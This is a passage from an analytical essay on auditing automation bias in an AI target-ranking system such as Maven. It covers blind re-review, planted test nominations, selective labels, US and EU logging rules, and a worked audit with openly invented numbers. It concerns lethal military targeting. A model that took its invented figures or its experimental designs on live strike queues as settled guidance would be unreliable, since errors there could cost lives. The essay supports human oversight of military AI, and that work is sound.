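The ranker version may be hard to identify. CSIS describes a Palantir demonstration in which Maven took in detections from another company's AI system, so a single queue could depend on several models that change at different times. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the current US policy on AI in national security, directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The Pentagon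 should therefore at least be able to learn when a vendor changes a ranker.

Recording reviewers' reasons is useful but can distort their decisions. If reviewers have to justify only rejections, approving becomes the easier choice. It is better to ask for a reason either way, with a short menu of answers that an auditor can count and a space for reasons not on the menu.

### Blind re-review

An auditor also needs a measure of merit that doesn't come from the ranker. The auditor can get one by drawing a random sample of old nominations, including rejected and unopened ones, and removing the rank, score, tier, recommendation and first decision. Analysts who have not seen the files then judge them in random order.

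Their grades will contain errors, and adjusting for imperfect grades removed only about a quarter of the false gap in the first invented queue. But an auditor who knows how often the analyst is right, 80% of the time in that example, can correct for the errors. That analyst graded 340 of the 500 nominations in the top half as strong. If S of the 500 really are strong, then

0.8 × S + 0.2 × (500 − S) = 340,

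which gives S = 400. Reviewers approved 390 nominations in the top half, and the analyst graded 294 of those as strong. If A of the approved nominations really are strong, then

0.8 × A + 0.2 × (390 − A) = 294,

which gives A = 360. Reviewers therefore approved 360 of 400 strong nominations (90%) and 30 of 100 weak ones (30%). The same calculation for the bottom half gives the same two rates, so the false gap disappears.

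The auditor can estimate the 80% by having two analysts grade each file independently. If each is right with probability a, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement on 68% of files implies that a is 0.8, assuming they do better than chance.

The correction works only under the strong assumption that each analyst's mistakes are unrelated to the other analysts' and to the first reviewer's. If a blurry truck looks like a missile launcher to everyone, the analysts will agree too often, the auditor will overestimate their accuracy, and part of the false gap will remain.

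The organization could avoid having to estimate merit by running the re-review as an experiment. Software would show the original rank and score to a randomly chosen half of the analysts and hide them from the other half, much as Northampton County withheld its risk scores. The auditor would check whether the gap in approvals between high- and low-ranked files is wider among analysts who saw the rank. This is much easier to justify than experimenting on a live queue, because no strike would depend on the answers.

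The lack of consequences is also the main weakness. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite evidence from medical imaging that experts perform differently in experiments than in clinical practice. Analysts who know that nobody will fire on the target may rely on the rank more because less is at stake, or rely on it less because they have more time. The comparison between the two halves would still be fair, but the effect could be larger or smaller in live work.

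### Planted nominations

Planted test items have known answers and can be used under normal working conditions. Airports routinely add simulated weapons to the X-ray images that baggage screeners check. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study that used such images to compare screeners working their usual 20-minute turns with others who could work for up to an hour. Both groups caught about the same share of the planted threats. Other researchers tested radar operators by mixing simulated data into live air traffic data.

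Ordinary records rarely show clearly how much reviewers depend on the score, or whether that dependence leads to mistakes. To test this, a targeting organization could plant files that reviewers should reject, such as one for a clinic that looks like a barracks from above, and give each file a high or low score at random. Suppose reviewers approve 30% of these files when the score is high and 10% when it is low. The 20-point difference measures dependence on the score, and every extra approval is a mistake.

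Planting test files is riskier in targeting than at an airport, where a false alarm usually means an unnecessary bag search. A planted target could end up on a real strike list, so the software has to block any approval of one before it reaches someone who could act on it. A reviewer who suspects a test may also approve a real nomination carelessly. Telling reviewers the answer as soon as they decide on a planted file would help, provided they can't identify test files beforehand. Planting only files that reviewers should reject would also help, because a reviewer who suspects a test would then have a reason to look harder for problems.

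The number of tests matters too. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss a theory that when people rarely find what they are looking for, they end each search sooner and want stronger evidence before saying yes. A queue full of planted clinics might therefore make reviewers more reluctant to approve anything, and the audit would no longer reflect their normal work.

Realistic fake files may be hard to make. A reviewer might recognize one because it has no live video or because nothing around the target ever moves. Old cases with settled answers are more convincing, but experienced reviewers may remember them.

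### Outcomes for approved targets only

Planted files can't show how often real nominations are wrong. To measure that, an organization has to find out what was at each site, and it mostly does so after a strike. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, in which the earlier decision determines which cases have a known outcome.

Cancer screening has the same problem, because women whom readers do not call back get no further tests. In the English data, screening detected cancer in 8,761 women, and symptoms revealed it in another 2,046 within three years. Without the follow-up, program staff would not have known that screening had missed nearly a fifth of these cancers. Later events occasionally expose a wrongly rejected target too, such as when someone launches a missile from the building. But no comparable event follows when a reviewer correctly rejects a house, and there may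 be nobody watching it.

The earlier queue with a hidden rank effect shows what this does to an audit. In each half, reviewers approved 330 nominations and rejected 170. Suppose the organization strikes every approved target and correctly learns which were strong. It finds 180 strong and 150 weak targets from the top half, and 270 strong and 60 weak from the bottom. Suppose it also somehow knows that the rejections in the top half were 20 strong and 150 weak. It still can't tell these two explanations apart:

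| Rejected in the bottom half | Approval of weak nominations, top and bottom | Approval of strong nominations, top and bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 30 strong, 140 weak | 50%, 30% | 90%, 90% |
| 110 strong, 60 weak | 50%, 50% | 90%, 71% |

The results of the strikes are identical in both cases, although reviewers in the first are too willing to approve weak nominations near the top of the queue and reviewers in the second are turning down good ones near the bottom.

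The remedy is to investigate a random sample of rejections. If the organization checked 50 of the 170 rejections in the bottom half, it would expect to find about 41 weak ones in the first case and 18 in the second. These checks would take surveillance time away from other work, so an organization might be tempted to skip them.

Even for approved targets, the recorded outcome is only as accurate as the assessment of the strike. The people who assess it may rely on the same bad map as the reviewers and the ranker. If that map still labels a school as a military building, they may record a successful hit. Such errors would be especially misleading in a rank audit if the same bad data also raised the nomination's score. High-ranked mistakes would then be the least likely to be recorded as mistakes, and the ranker would look more accurate than it is.

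The outcome of a strike can be hard to settle. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, describes an example from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm laborers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review that it opened after reporting by NPR. An auditor using the military's verdict would presumably count this as a correct nomination.

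Outside evidence, such as interviews with survivors, hospital records and commercial satellite images, can correct some of these errors. It covers some places much better than others, so the auditor should check whether high- and low-ranked targets were equally likely to get an outside investigation. Some militaries may have little record to correct. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticizes the British defense ministry for failing to record civilian harm.

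### What the rules require

No public US rule appears to require the military to log how each reviewer responds to a machine's nominations. Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update* explains that this phrase has no formal or agreed definition. The Department of Defense also expects AI in these weapons to follow its ethical principles. One of these, traceability, concerns auditable methods, data sources and documentation, but it does not list what to store about a person's decision. The directive also does not cover software that only recommends targets.

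In a June 2026 memorandum, the White House ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, the previous administration's policy on AI in national security. The deadline passed in early September, but as of early December no updated directive appears to be public. The June memorandum doesn't require logging of targeting decisions. It calls for a new governance policy with reporting requirements and for a classified annex, so logging rules may exist that outsiders can't see.

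Congress has considered more specific requirements. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defense bill would require records of "target selection data and logic". It would also create a repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The House committee's draft is less detailed about safeguards but would extend the Pentagon's rules to AI that supports target development or recommends engagements. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calls this extension a "big change".

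Two bills from June 2026 come closer to what an audit needs. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would require records of target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions, in enough detail for "post-engagement review of compliance". Records that meet this standard might still omit rejected nominations, which never lead to an engagement. The bill also applies only to weapon systems that use AI to generate, prioritize or recommend targets. It counts cuing targets to people as a function of such a system, but it is unclear whether separate planning software like Maven would qualify. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that selects targets should itself count as a weapon system, and under that definition the bill would cover software like Maven.

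Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* directly covers AI that recommends targets for lethal operations. Before anyone could deploy such a system, the act would require logging and record retention sufficient for oversight, investigation and after-action review. It does not specify which fields to record, so an organization could log every strike thoroughly and still be unable to say what rank a reviewer saw.

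European rules would not fill the gap. The EU's AI Act calls for automatic event logs in high-risk systems, but Article 2 exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The Act's most detailed logging rules, for remote biometric identification, require logs to identify the people who verified each result, but to keep the input data only for searches that produced a match. If a targeting organization followed the same rules, an auditor would again lack data on the rejections.

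The principles for responsible use of AI that NATO adopted in 2021 include traceability. Like the Pentagon's version, this is a general commitment that lets each military choose which records to keep. The lack of a specific requirement affects allies directly, since some of them also use Maven, according to CSIS.

Public descriptions of Maven leave unclear what it stores. Because users work in a single interface, the software could in principle record every step from checking a label to ordering a strike, but CSIS does not mention a log of users' decisions. An ordinary security log might already contain many of the necessary fields, or it might record only who logged in and which targets they approved.

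### Who could run the audit

An auditor would need access to classified records and independence from the people who run the software, and few offices have both. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office took over Maven in the spring of 2026, according to CSIS. That office could probably get the logs most easily, but it would be auditing its own flagship product.

The Pentagon's operational test office is more independent, and the Senate committee's draft would give it a larger role in checking autonomous systems. But Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds. Staff who work on preventing civilian harm might also be suitable. Gallego (2026), a senator from Arizona, asked the defense secretary in June what civilian-harm capacity the department had assigned to AI decision-support systems. A week later, he told NOTUS that the secretary's office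 had not replied (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

The department's inspector general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, both have staff with security clearances. According to CSIS, an April 2025 GAO report on the wider command-and-control effort that includes Maven found no framework for guiding that effort and little tracking of progress toward concrete goals. Either office would still depend on the Pentagon having kept the right records.

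Outside researchers could use made-up data to write the analysis plan and the code without seeing any targets. Cleared staff could then run the code on the real records, and the organization would release only aggregate figures, such as the estimated rank effect and its margin of error. Publishing the plan first would keep anyone from choosing a flattering comparison afterward. Even aggregate figures may be sensitive. Shabibi reports that the number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven aided is still classified.

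### When reviewers know about the audit

Reviewers may change their behavior once they learn that someone is checking whether they follow the machine. They might read files more carefully, though perhaps only while the audit lasts. They might also improve the audit's numbers without improving their decisions, by leaving each file open for an extra minute, pasting in a stock reason, or rejecting a few high-ranked nominations to look independent.

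In the first invented queue, the 36-point gap in approvals between the top and bottom halves came entirely from merit. If reviewers rejected a random tenth of the top-half nominations they would otherwise have approved, they would turn down 36 strong nominations for no good reason. The gap would shrink to 28 points, and a commander who judged reviewers by that gap would mistake this for an improvement.

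Knowing about the audit could also make reviewers defer more to the machine. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that responsibility for using AI lawfully "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". A detailed log is therefore evidence about individual reviewers, which would give them more reason to avoid blame by agreeing with the machine. They may also stop writing down doubts about targets they approve, and those notes would be among the most useful parts of the file.

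Records made before anyone planned the audit are the best protection, since reviewers had no reason to shape them. For later periods, a small permanent audit is better than an announced inspection, because reviewers tend to get used to an audit that is always running. The organization can tell reviewers that it runs tests without saying which nominations are involved, much as the English screening trial kept readers from guessing their group. It should also keep the estimated rank effect out of individual performance reviews, partly because one reviewer's decisions are usually too few to measure it well.

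## A worked audit of a target queue with invented numbers

Suppose a cell of 24 reviewers has kept all the records an audit needs. Everything about the cell is invented, including the true effect of rank, so we can check how close each method comes to the truth.

### The invented cell

The cell reviews 12,000 nominations (500 per reviewer) over 120 shifts. A ranker scores each nomination from 0 to 100 and labels it high priority (70 or above), medium (from 40 up to 70) or low (below 40). Reviewers see the label but not the score, and they open every file before their shift ends.

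| Tier | Nominations | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3,000 | 2,040 | 68% |
| Medium | 4,000 | 1,640 | 41% |
| Low | 5,000 | 1,400 | 28% |

In this invented queue, every nomination starts with a 15% chance of approval. Confirmation by a second sensor adds 30 percentage points, suspicious movement on live video adds 35, and the high-priority label adds 8. The order in which reviewers see nominations of the same tier has no effect.

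A second sensor confirms 80% of high-tier nominations and 40% of medium-tier ones. The video shows suspicious movement for 60% of the high tier and 40% of the medium tier. The approval rates, in percent, are therefore

high: 15 + 0.8 × 30 + 0.6 × 35 + 8 = 68

medium: 15 + 0.4 × 30 + 0.4 × 35 = 41.

Of the 27-point gap, 12 points come from the second sensor, 7 from the video and 8 from the label. The auditor doesn't know any of these three figures. The cell's log records whether a second sensor confirmed the target, but not what reviewers saw on the video.

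### Adjusting for logged features

The obvious first step is to compare nominations with the same sensor record.

| | High tier | Medium tier | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second sensor confirmed | 74% | 59% | 15 |
| No confirmation | 44% | 29% | 15 |
| All nominations | 68% | 41% | 27 |

Of the 15-point adjusted gap, 8 points come from the label and 7 from the video. The ranker also used the video, so the video tends to look worse for the target in high-tier nominations, even when the sensor records match. An auditor who attributed all 15 points to the machine's influence would report nearly twice the true figure of 8.

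Logging more features may help less than one would hope. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) compared adjusted estimates with the results of 663 randomized advertising experiments on Facebook. Two methods adjusted for more than 5,000 features of each user with flexible machine-learning models. For outcomes such as viewing a page, the median experiment found that ads raised the rate by 29%, while the median estimate was 83% with the better method and 173% with the other. For purchases, the median was 5% in the experiments and 24% and 64% with the two methods. The researchers attribute the errors more to the data than to the models, because Facebook did not keep the details of each auction that decided who saw an ad.

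If a targeting organization logged everything its ranker uses, the logged features would fully determine the tier. No high-tier nomination would have an exact match in the medium tier, so the auditor could compare only near matches on either side of the cutoff.

An auditor can test whether reviewers use information that the log lacks. The test in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) pairs cases with nearly identical recorded features and repeatedly swaps the experts' decisions within pairs at random. If the real decisions fit the outcomes better than almost all of the swapped sets, the experts probably know something that the features leave out. Emergency physicians deciding whether to hospitalize patients with gastrointestinal bleeding passed this test, even though a standard risk score was arguably more accurate.

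For approvals, the auditor finds pairs of nominations with the same label and logged features, where reviewers approved one and rejected the other. The auditor keeps the pairs in which a later investigation found exactly one valid target, then counts how often reviewers approved that one. If they did so in 70 of 100 pairs, the probability of a split at least that lopsided by chance alone is less than 1 in 10,000. The auditor should then distrust the 15-point gap, because the information missing from the log may also differ between tiers. The test requires outcomes for rejected nominations, so the organization would have to investigate some of them.

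### Order, boundary and two rankers

Throughout the 120 shifts, software shuffled the display order of the high tier, which had about 25 nominations per shift. Reviewers approved 73% of the half that the machine ranked higher and 63% of the other half. They approved 68.2% of nominations in the first half of the display order and 67.8% of those in the second half. That difference is 0.4 points, with a margin of error of 3.3 points, so the 10-point gap by machine rank must come mostly from merit. The shuffle can't measure the effect of the tier label, because every shuffled nomination has the same label.

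To measure the label's effect, the auditor can look for a jump in the approval rate at the cutoff score of 70, as in the Kentucky bail study. There are 1,400 nominations within 10 points of the cutoff on each side. Lines fitted to the approval rates reach 50% at the cutoff from below and 58% from above, so the jump is 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

The cell also ran two versions of its ranker on every nomination and randomly chose which version's label reviewers saw, much as in the admissions experiment. For 1,600 nominations, one version assigned high priority and the other medium. Reviewers approved 57% of the 800 shown as high and 50% of the 800 shown as medium, a difference of 7 percentage points with a margin of error of about 5.

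| Analysis | Result, in points | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gap, high and medium tiers | 27 | Label, logged merit and unlogged merit |
| Gap after adjustment | 15 | Label and unlogged merit |
| Shuffle within the high tier | 0.4 ± 3.3 | Display order |
| Jump at the boundary | 8 ± 7 | Label, for nominations scoring about 70 |
| Two ranker versions | 7 ± 5 | Label, for nominations the versions put in different tiers |

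A critic could correctly quote the 27 and a defender the 0.4 from the same cell, because the two figures measure different things. Moving a nomination from third place to twentieth within the high tier does not change its label, so the label can have a substantial effect even if order has none.

The last two results measure nearly the same thing, and the difference between 7 and 8 is well within the margin of error. In a real cell, the results could also differ because they cover different nominations.

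### How many nominations an audit needs

An auditor should work out the necessary sample before starting. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the usual formula for comparing two proportions, p₁ and p₂, in groups of equal size:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here n is the number of nominations in each group, or *arm*. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The squared term is 7.85 before rounding. To detect approval rates of 60% and 55%, the auditor needs

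7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530 per arm.

For 60% and 50%, the figure is

7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.10² ≈ 385 per arm.

A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) gives samples of 1,534 and 388. With either formula, halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample.

The difference in the formula should be the smallest one the organization would act on. Gan warns that even a modest overestimate of the effect can leave a study too small. The invented shuffle had 1,500 nominations per arm, enough to detect a 5-point effect at that tier's approval rate. The comparison of ranker versions had 800 per arm, enough to detect an 8-point effect but not a 5-point one.

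A boundary analysis needs more because the label and the score rise together. The auditor has to separate the jump at the cutoff from the ordinary upward slope of approvals, and a few unusual nominations near the cutoff can shift one into the other. If r is the correlation between label and score, fitting straight lines multiplies the necessary sample by

1 / (1 − r²).

*Power Calculations for Regression Discontinuity Evaluations*, on the World Bank blog Development Impact, gives a multiplier of 2.75 if scores follow a bell curve centered on the cutoff and 4 if they are spread evenly around it. With a multiplier of 4, detecting a jump from 55% to 60% would take about 12,200 nominations near the boundary, more than the cell reviewed in all three tiers.

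Real studies can need even more cases, because they discard those far from the cutoff. *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education* (Deke and Dragoset, 2012) used data from four education studies and found that a boundary analysis needed 9 to 17 times as many schools or students as a randomized trial.

Published boundary studies are often too small. *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design* (2021) examined 64 analyses in political science and found that only 22% had 80% power to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. For an approval rate near 50%, 0.2 standard deviations is 10 percentage points.

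The invented boundary analysis has the same weakness. It has 80% power only for jumps of about 10.5 points or more, and would miss a true 8-point effect more than 40% of the time. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) recommends reporting the *minimum detectable effect*, here about 10.5 points, for a finished study because power calculated from the observed effect is often unreliable. A commander who reads "no significant jump" would then also know how large a jump the audit could have missed.

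### Repeated decisions by the same reviewer

The 12,000 decisions come from only 24 people, and some people approve more readily than others. How much this matters depends on how the cell assigned the labels. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, discuss a standard formula in which the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

1 + ρ_d × ρ_t × m.

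Here ρ_d measures how alike one reviewer's decisions are after accounting for the treatment, ρ_t measures how alike the treatments of that reviewer's nominations are, and m is the number of decisions per reviewer. If software draws a label separately for each nomination, ρ_t is about zero and the factor is about 1. If 12 reviewers always see labels and the other 12 never do, ρ_t is 1. Even with a ρ_d of only 0.05, the factor is then

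1 + 0.05 × 1 × 500 = 26.

The 12,000 decisions would be worth only about 460 independent ones.

Abadie and colleagues show that this formula can mislead. They say an analyst should base the decision to adjust for clustering on how the study selected the groups and assigned the treatment, not on whether the adjustment changes the answer. In their simulation, the treatment had an effect of +1 in half of 100 groups and −1 in the rest. The usual adjustment raised the standard error 25-fold, from 0.004 to 0.100. The smaller standard error was correct because the data included every group and the treatment was random within each.

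Suppose that, in the cell, the label adds 16 points for half of the 24 reviewers and nothing for the others. The average effect for these 24 people is 8 points, and the auditor can describe them without widening the margin to account for their differences. To predict how future reviewers would behave, the auditor has to treat the 24 as a sample, and the differences between them alone add a margin of about 3 points.

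There is still an argument for assigning labels by reviewer. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that seeing a machine's advice on some cases can change how people use it on others. In one of their models, people follow advice more when they see it more often. Suppose reviewers follow a recommendation 40% of the time when half of their files have one and 60% of the time when all do, and following it raises approvals by 20 points. An audit that hides recommendations on half of each reviewer's files would find an effect of 8 points, but showing them on every file would raise approvals by 12.

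The error can also go the other way, since people may ignore a machine that flags too much. Raji and Liu simulated several such patterns with data from a Wisconsin trial of bail risk scores. How they assigned cases changed the estimated effect for one group of defendants by up to a factor of ten. The simulated judges behaved as the models assumed, so this is evidence of how large the problem could be, but not that real judges act this way. The invented cell mostly avoids this problem because every file has a label and the draw changes only which label it gets.

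### Urgent nominations and routed cases

A missile launcher that is about to move may get a high score because it is urgent, and reviewers may approve it more readily for the same reason. This inflates the raw gap. It also affects the boundary analysis if the software promotes urgent nominations into the high tier. If 30% of nominations just above the cutoff are urgent, compared with 10% just below it, and urgency makes approval 20 points more likely, the jump in approval there will be 12 points instead of 8. To check for this, the auditor needs a record of how long analysts expected each opportunity to last. If the share of urgent nominations jumps at the cutoff, the auditor can repeat the analysis without them.

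Routing can create a false gap too. Suppose supervisors send most of the clear cases to a lenient group of reviewers. This group approves 70% of its nominations whatever their label, while a stricter group approves 40%. If the lenient group gets 80% of the high tier and 20% of the medium tier, approval rates will be 64% and 46%. The 18-point gap disappears when the auditor compares decisions within each group.

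Routing also makes it hard to compare reviewers. A reviewer who gets only clear cases may seem independent of the label because the label has little chance to change their decisions. The cell can check this by assigning a random tenth of its nominations without regard to difficulty and comparing reviewers on those.

If supervisors use the label to decide who reads a file, randomizing the label doesn't isolate its effect on approval, because showing "high" would also change the reviewer. The software should therefore assign the reviewer before drawing the label, and the auditor should check that the same people reviewed files in both arms.

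### Limited strike capacity

So far, one approval has not affected another. That changes if there are more good nominations than available strikes. Suppose there are twenty near-tied nominations and ten strikes, and ten nominations chosen at random get the high label. Reviewers approve six of those and four of the others, a difference of 20 percentage points. If all twenty had the high label, reviewers would still approve ten, so the label affects which nominations they approve but not how many. Statisticians call it *interference* when one item's treatment affects another item's outcome.

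Lee and colleagues expected interference to be negligible in college admissions, partly because there were so many applicants. A shift with twenty nominations and ten strikes is much more susceptible to interference.

Online marketplaces have a similar problem when customers compete for the same stock. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) found that interference accounted for at least 32.6% of one estimate at Airbnb. *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (2020) reports that ignoring interference typically led to "one to two times overestimation" in advertising experiments. The paper's solution was to split each advertiser's budget so that the treated and untreated groups could not compete for the same money.

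A targeting cell could similarly reserve five strikes for each group of ten nominations. Reviewers would approve five in each, so the difference in approvals would be zero, which is the correct answer if the question is whether the label increases the total number of strikes. But reserving real strikes for an experiment could mean passing over a better target, so this check should be run in an exercise. In live data, the auditor can compare shifts that had strikes to spare with shifts that ran out. If the label's effect is 8 points on the first kind and 14 on the second, competition probably explains some of the difference, though busy shifts may differ in other ways.

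The correction matters if it would change what the organization does with the result. *When Does Interference Matter?* (2024) notes that researchers have paid much more attention to the size of this bias than to whether it changes decisions. An organization that would redesign the label for any effect above 5 points would do so whether the estimate was 8 points or 14.

Reviewers' time is limited too. Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions*, study trials in which participants wait for help from a small staff, such as a program in Kenya that contacts tuberculosis patients who stop reporting that they have taken their medicine. They show that beyond some point, enrolling more people without adding staff shrinks the effect and makes it harder to detect. Similarly, an auditor who doubles the nominations to get a bigger sample could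 create a backlog of files that nobody reads. Boutilier and colleagues recommend reporting service levels with the results, which for a target audit would include the number of reviewers, the waiting time and the share of nominations that expired.

### A ranker retrained on past approvals

If the organization trains its next ranker on approvals, the training data will include the label's effect on reviewers. Suppose trucks near bridges and trucks near depots are equally good targets, and reviewers would approve half of each without labels. The first ranker labels the bridge trucks high priority, which raises their approval rate to 58%. A new ranker trained on these decisions ranks bridge trucks higher and also labels them high priority. It predicts approvals more accurately than a ranker that treats both kinds of truck alike, so the organization may mistake the error for an improvement.

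This makes adjustment even less reliable, because an auditor who uses the new score to measure merit would be adjusting for part of the old label's effect. A random draw between two retrained versions still gives a valid estimate, but both versions may have learned to favor bridge trucks, and the draw would then rarely change a bridge truck's label.

The cell should freeze the ranker while the audit runs. *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (2025) proposes a ranking experiment for marketplaces and likewise recommends using it in short tests that limit such feedback, and in settings with slack supply.

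The auditor can check whether feedback has already happened by comparing the current ranker with one trained only on decisions that reviewers made without seeing labels. Both rankers score a sample of old nominations that analysts have graded blind. If the current ranker is better at predicting approvals but no better at predicting the blind grades, it has probably learned some of the label's effect.

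### Live queues, exercises and replay

Shuffling near-tied nominations in a live queue is fairly easy to defend if none of them is urgent and reviewers will read them all, though it delays some of them. The test can't measure the effect of moving a nomination a long way, and it leaves out urgent nominations, which may be the ones reviewers check least.

Randomizing labels in a live queue is harder to justify. The most defensible form is the *tie-breaker design*, which randomizes only within a band around the cutoff and leaves clear cases alone. Kluger and Owen (2021) prove in *Tie-breaker designs provide more efficient kernel estimates than regression discontinuity designs* that, with large samples, an ordinary boundary analysis needs about 2.8 times as many cases as a tie-breaker design to estimate the effect at the cutoff equally well.

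In the invented cell, the band of scores from 65 to 75 might contain 1,400 nominations, half on each side of the cutoff. A random draw of labels would move about 350 from medium to high and about 350 from high to medium. If the true effect of the high label is 8 percentage points, reviewers would approve about 28 more of the first group and 28 fewer of the second. The total would not change, but about 28 nominations would be approved because of the draw, and each approval could lead to a strike. The draw is less arbitrary than it sounds because the scores are nearly tied and a slightly different model might have assigned the same labels, but that argument is less convincing when people could be killed than it is for college applications.

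The draw could instead only lower labels, so that it never makes an approval more likely. The cell would then have about 350 nominations per arm instead of 700, and would need more than 200 shifts for 80% power to detect an 8-point effect. The cell would also miss some valid targets, which could put friendly troops at risk.

Designers can experiment much more freely in an exercise, where they can even include labels they know to be wrong. In the simulated-missile study by Holbrook and colleagues, participants reversed their decision about whether to fire in 62% of the cases where the robot disagreed at random. When it agreed, they kept their original identification 99% of the time. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and participants said they took the task seriously. But the task was far from real targeting, so although the 62% is a good reason to test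 the cell, it is a poor estimate of the result. An exercise with the cell's own reviewers, software and pace would be more informative, though the reviewers would still know that nobody could die.

Replaying past nominations with random labels uses real cases, and no strike depends on the answers. Like any blind re-review, it lacks the pressure and consequences of live work. If the cell did not store its live video, the replayed files will also be more ambiguous than the originals, and reviewers may rely more on the label. The replay might then find an effect of 12 points when the live effect is 8.

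The cell should probably start with replay, because it takes few resources and puts nobody at risk, and shuffle near-tied live nominations to study the effect of order. It should randomize labels in a live queue only as a last resort, if replay and exercises disagree so much that the organization can't decide whether to change the label.

### Wording the finding

The report to the commander should lead with an estimate of the label's effect alone, along with its interval. The 27-point and 15-point gaps are useful background, but neither estimates the machine's influence. The report also shouldn't say that order has no effect, since the shuffle could have missed an effect of a few points.

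An effect of 7 percentage points could arise because all reviewers respond slightly to the label or because a few respond strongly, so it does not show that reviewers follow the machine 7% of the time. Multiplying the effect by the 3,000 nominations in the high tier gives an estimate of 210 approvals caused by the label. In the invented cell, this is close to the true figure of 240 only because the label has the same effect on every nomination, which a real auditor would not know.

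The finding should not include a claim about how much human review is worth. Even if the test by Alur and colleagues confirms that reviewers know things the log omits, that knowledge may not improve decisions. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that a person's extra information has value only if it can change which action is best. Suppose a machine gives a nomination an 85% chance of being a valid target, and watching the video changes this to 75% or 95% with equal probability. If approval requires a 70% chance, the reviewer has learned something but should approve either way. If it requires 80%, the video changes the decision half the time.

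Shah and colleagues found the same pattern with five radiologists and an X-ray model. When they set the penalties for errors so that few of the model's predictions fell near the decision threshold, about 97% of the strongest disagreements between a radiologist and the model made no difference to the estimated best decision.

A fair statement of the cell's result would be:

> Across 120 shifts in this cell, showing a nomination as high instead of medium priority raised its chance of approval by about 7 percentage points (95% interval: 2 to 12). This estimate covers nominations that two versions of the ranker placed in different tiers. Changing the order of nominations within the high tier had no detectable effect, and an effect larger than about 4 points is unlikely. Reviewers opened every file, and strike capacity did not run out. The audit did not test whether the approvals were correct.
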